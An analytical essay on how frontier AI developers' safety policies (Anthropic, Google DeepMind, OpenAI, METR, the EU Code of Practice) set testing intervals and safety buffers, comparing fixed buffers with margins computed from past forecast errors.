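The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed Anthropic to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, aiming for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute.

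Anthropic said it chose a buffer of six because that is larger than the factor of four in effective compute between rounds of tests, so training could safely continue while the tests were running. A model that only just fails to trigger the tests in one round may have four times the effective compute by the next, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the threshold. The policy includes no calculation showing that 1.5 is enough, or that six is better than five or ten.

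A buffer measured in compute also gives less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example of a normal pace. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts 2.2 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, these times fall to 4.9 and 1.1 months. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards would then be late even if it started as soon as a model entered the buffer.

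In practice the buffer depended on a test score. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic listed five example tasks and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that passed half the tasks would trigger the response, and Anthropic described this 50% threshold as a conservative choice to create the buffer. Nothing in the policy connects the threshold to a factor of six in compute. Anthropic also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, but the forecasts were only meant to inform people such as its executives and board and had no effect on the size of the buffer.

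Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0, in October 2024. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer it should require, though it still called this an aspirational goal. It was willing to rely on rough predictions for the time being because, it said, capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months. The shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and they had finished their latest round three days late.

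Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025 and kept the fourfold and six-month triggers. In place of a numerical buffer, it had several looser precautions:

- Anthropic would leave "headroom" in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after testing. It gave no size for this and called the effects very difficult to estimate.
- If a model was just below a threshold, a designated officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.
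- If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.
- Staff would informally forecast how the model would score at the next round of tests. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

The last of these could have become a calibration record, because each round of tests would have produced a forecast and, up to six months later, an outcome to compare it with.

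Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this system on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer tests at a set multiple of compute, and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months arguing that its models are safe enough. It wrote that it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps the same schedule but now allows a report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication.

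A reporting schedule limits how old the analysis can get, but it does not limit how far a model can advance between reports. Under version 3.4, the information in one report could be about seven months old when the next appears. In the running example, the 90% upper bound rises by 2.7 doublings in that time. Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each Risk Report reviews changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally and missed safety goals. The list does not include checking earlier capability forecasts against what happened.

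### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and METR

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (17 May 2024) also used a factor of six, but as an evaluation interval. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It said only that its early-warning tests would provide an "adequate" buffer to cover the gap between rounds. The commentary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* reasonably read this as a buffer of at least sixfold, since a smaller one could let a model cross a capability threshold between tests. A buffer of exactly sixfold would still leave no room for training during the tests, whereas Anthropic's left a factor of 1.5.

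The risk management process in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) does not include the sixfold interval, or specify any other multiple of compute or number of months. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if their capabilities have changed enough to matter. It uses adjustable "alert thresholds", as it did in its February 2025 framework.

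A computed margin could supply the missing number. If assessments were six months apart, the 90% bound in the running example would rise by 2.3 doublings between them, so the alert threshold would have to be at least 2.3 doublings below the critical level. A developer that also needed six months to build safeguards after the alert would have to set the threshold 4.6 doublings below. But if the timing of assessments depends on release dates, the developer first has to set a maximum time between assessments.

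Google DeepMind may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Sometimes this will be correct, because the test was too easy. But it also lets the company shrink a buffer when keeping it would be most expensive, so an auditor should ask when and why the company made each change.

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 as a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

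That second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to "appropriate safety margins". Its example is a rule OpenAI has used, which treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026.

The rule requires safety to be shown, so the size of the margin depends on how good the tests are. With weak tests, OpenAI could rule out very little and would have to act early. The rule also sets no number that anyone could check afterwards. The framework's only fixed schedule for its models is a decision every six months on whether to update the safety report for the most capable ones.

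METR's template policy comes closest to a computed margin. Under it, a developer runs a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute or at least every six months, and works out how scores on hazardous tasks change with compute. Before each scale-up, the developer writes a safety case stating how much more training would be safe. An outside organisation has to approve the safety case, and the developer has to stop at the approved limit. METR mentions a safety margin in a footnote but doesn't give its size. The developer could calculate the margin from the errors of its earlier scaling predictions and train only up to the point where the upper bound on its predicted score reaches the threshold.

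| Policy | Testing or reporting schedule | Buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× effective compute, and every 3 months | 6× effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Adequate" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4× effective compute, or 6 months of improvements | Headroom of no stated size |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before first external release, then after material changes | Alert thresholds of no stated size |
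| OpenAI, May 2026 | Decision every 6 months on updating the safety report | "Appropriate" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | None stated |

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules now refer to both forecasts and safety margins. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code define measurable "risk tiers" that work as capability thresholds, including at least one that their model has not reached.

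Under Measure 1.1, a developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer may use surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.5 adds that developers should make their best efforts to collect relevant information from models on the market.

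Measure 4.1 covers the decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. The developer has to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- Capabilities may improve after the assessment.
- The assessment itself may be wrong. The European Commission gives under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as examples.
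- Safeguards may fail, for instance because someone gets around them.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to describe its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

The reference to historical accuracy is close to a request for a calibration record. But it is only an example, and neither measure sets a method, a miss rate or a minimum size for the margin, so a developer might try to comply with a paragraph of reasoning or with a conformal margin. The Code also applies the margin to the decision about a particular model and does not require one for the timeline in Measure 1.1. A forecast that gave only a median date could therefore meet the wording of that measure if the developer explained the forecast's uncertainty.

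A developer that wanted to use a computed margin could report the following for the running example:

- **Timeline:** a central estimate of 16.8 months and an earliest crossing date of 11.0 months, with 90% coverage.
- **Historical accuracy:** nineteen past errors, which support 90% coverage on average and at least 77% with 95% confidence if they are independent draws from one distribution.
- **Conditions under which the margin fails:** progress more than about 1.5 times as fast as forecast, or errors that grow faster than in proportion to the length of the forecast.
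- **Not covered:** under-elicitation common to every model in the record, and failures of safeguards. These need separate allowances.

The public may not see these details. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of each developer's framework, but OpenAI describes its published document as a summary. The summary contains no timeline estimates, but the full version may.

### Auditing a fixed buffer

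A regulator can use past forecast errors to test a buffer that a developer chose by judgment. Suppose a developer always adds two doublings of capability to its twelve-month forecasts. In the example record, only the error of 2.2 doublings exceeds this buffer, so it would have been large enough for eighteen of the nineteen forecasts, or about 95%.

Nineteen forecasts leave a lot of room for luck. The 95% lower limit on the true coverage is the value at which eighteen or more successes would have only a 5% chance. One of the nineteen errors also exceeds the 90% conformal margin, so the limit is the same as for that margin, about 77%. The same calculation for other buffers gives:

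| Buffer (doublings of capability) | Misses in 19 forecasts | Observed coverage | 95% lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 4 | 79% | 58% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 2.6 | 0 | 100% | 85% |

Even the buffer that never failed can't be shown to have 90% coverage, because that would take at least 29 forecasts without a miss. The limits also assume that the errors are independent draws from one distribution and that the developer fixed the buffer before seeing them. If the developer chose a buffer of two doublings because only one past error was larger, the audit would have to use new forecasts.

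The auditor should also look at when the errors occurred. None of the first nine errors was above 0.5 doublings, so the two-doubling buffer was at least four times as large as those forecasts needed. The errors had been rising before the miss, which was the eighteenth forecast. Correcting for that trend gave a 90% margin of about 2.65 doublings, so the buffer is now too small if the errors keep rising.

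A buffer of constant size also doesn't account for the length of the forecast. If errors grow in proportion to time, the 90% margin is 0.4 doublings for a three-month forecast and 3.2 for a two-year one. A two-doubling buffer is therefore far too cautious at three months and too small at two years.

Anthropic's fourfold interval equals two doublings of effective compute. An auditor can't compare it directly with errors measured in doublings of a time horizon, because the conversion depends on how much capability each doubling of compute adds, and that amount changes.

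The same compute buffer in a developer's policy can cover different amounts of capability growth, depending on how fast time horizons double. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 3.2 doublings. A buffer of two compute doublings then corresponds to 1.08 doublings of capability if time horizons double every seven months, and 2.1 if they double every 3.6 months. On the example record, a buffer of 1.08 capability doublings would have failed four times, and a buffer of 2.1 would have failed once.

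Effective compute can also leave out some progress. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic defined it by a model's performance after pretraining, the initial stage of training. Anthropic counted improvements made after that stage in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them. A new fine-tuning method could therefore bring a model closer to a threshold without using up any of a buffer measured in effective compute.

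A direct audit of Anthropic's sixfold buffer would need different data, from model lines that triggered a warning test and later reached the threshold. The auditor would compare each line's effective compute at the two points, and the buffer would have failed wherever effective compute had grown less than sixfold. Few developers have crossed enough hazardous thresholds to supply such cases, so in practice an auditor would have to use ordinary benchmarks and assume that the ratios are similar.

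### The case for each approach

A fixed buffer doesn't require data on past forecast errors, so a developer can use one for a new kind of hazard as soon as it identifies the hazard. A fixed buffer is also easy to explain to a board or a court, and it doesn't shrink after a few years in which forecasts happen to be accurate, as a computed margin can.

Publishing a number also makes shortfalls easier to identify. Anthropic could report that some of its tests fell short of the sixfold requirement because the requirement was definite. A company that had promised only an "adequate" buffer would find it much harder to determine that it had failed to keep one.

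Computed margins are easier to manipulate than fixed buffers because the developer has to make more choices. If it found excuses to void the three largest errors in the example record, the 90% margin would fall from 1.6 doublings to 1.1, and the upper bound from 4.6 to 4.1. That is below the threshold of 4.2, so the developer could wait. It could get a similar result by switching to a more favorable benchmark or forecast length. Fixing the rules in advance and giving an outsider a copy makes this harder, but a regulator has to check that the developer followed them. A fixed buffer leaves less to check, although a developer can still weaken it by choosing an easier test or rewriting the policy.

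The computed margin has three advantages. It comes with a stated miss rate, so outsiders can eventually show that the margin is wrong. It also grows when forecasts get worse. After the error of 2.2, a developer using a 95% margin would have had to plan for another error of that size, while one with a two-doubling buffer could have called the miss bad luck and changed nothing. Finally, a computed margin rewards good forecasting, because a developer that reduces its errors can safely wait longer, whereas a fixed buffer gives careful and careless forecasters the same allowance.

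A fixed buffer is most useful when the record is short or conditions have just changed, as is true of most hazardous capabilities today. For capabilities that developers measure often, a computed margin is more useful. Replacing one with the other everywhere would therefore be a mistake.

### Using the larger of the two

A developer can calculate a margin from its past errors, set a minimum by judgement, and use whichever is larger:

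margin = max(computed margin, judged floor)

Capability exceeds the combined bound only if it exceeds both separate bounds, so the combined miss rate can't be higher than the miss rate of either one. If the errors are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee for the computed margin still holds, however badly the developer chose the floor. Without exchangeability, the floor still gives some protection, though nobody can say how much.

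The example record shows the effect. Suppose the developer starts with nine errors and recalculates its 90% margin after each of the next ten outcomes:

| Rule | Misses in ten forecasts | Average margin (doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computed margin only | 5 | 0.95 |
| Fixed buffer of 1.0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Larger of computed margin and 1.0 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Fixed buffer of 1.5 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Larger of computed margin and 1.5 | 1 | 1.57 |

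The floor helps early on, when the computed margin is still based on small past errors, and the computed margin helps later, once the record includes larger ones. With a floor of 1.5, the combination avoids one of the fixed buffer's two misses and adds an average of only 0.07 doublings. The record is invented and its errors rise steadily, so a real one might show a smaller benefit. As far as is known, nobody has tested the rule on real capability forecasts.

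The floor should be based on risks that the record can't contain. For example, a developer might think progress could run at 1.3 times the forecast pace. That would add 0.9 doublings over the year, which the developer could use as a floor. But taking the larger of the floor and the computed margin doesn't cover faster progress combined with an ordinary forecasting error. If both could happen together, the developer should multiply the forecast number of doublings by 1.3 and then add the computed margin.

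If there are too few past errors for the chosen coverage, the computed margin is infinite, and so is the larger of the computed margin and the floor. The developer can then lower the coverage to a level the record supports, such as 6/7 for six errors, and compare the resulting finite margin with the floor. It should report the lower coverage. If there are no past errors to compute from, the floor is the whole margin, and the developer should describe it as a judgement with no stated coverage.

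Because the floor rests on judgement, the developer has to write down the reasons for it. For the running example, the entry might contain:

- **Forecast:** 3 doublings in twelve months, with the threshold at 4.2.
- **Computed margin:** 1.6 doublings, from nineteen errors at a 10% miss rate.
- **Floor:** 2.0 doublings, with the date, the names of the people who set it and the evidence they used.
- **Margin used:** 2.0 doublings, giving an upper bound of 5.0.
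- **Decision:** the date on which work on the safeguards has to start.
- **Review:** the evidence that would justify raising or lowering the floor.

The entry also has to specify how the floor applies to shorter forecasts. If the floor shrinks in proportion to the forecast length, the earliest crossing is in month 10.1, so six months of work has to start by month 4.1. If it stays at 2.0 doublings for every forecast length, the earliest crossing is in month 8.8, and the work has to start by month 2.8.

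A developer should be free to raise the floor at any time. Lowering it should require approval from someone outside the team that wants to release the model, and the lower floor should not apply to a model that has already triggered an alert. The European Commission asks developers that sign the Code to keep a dated log of how and why they change their frameworks, and changes to the floor could go in the same log.
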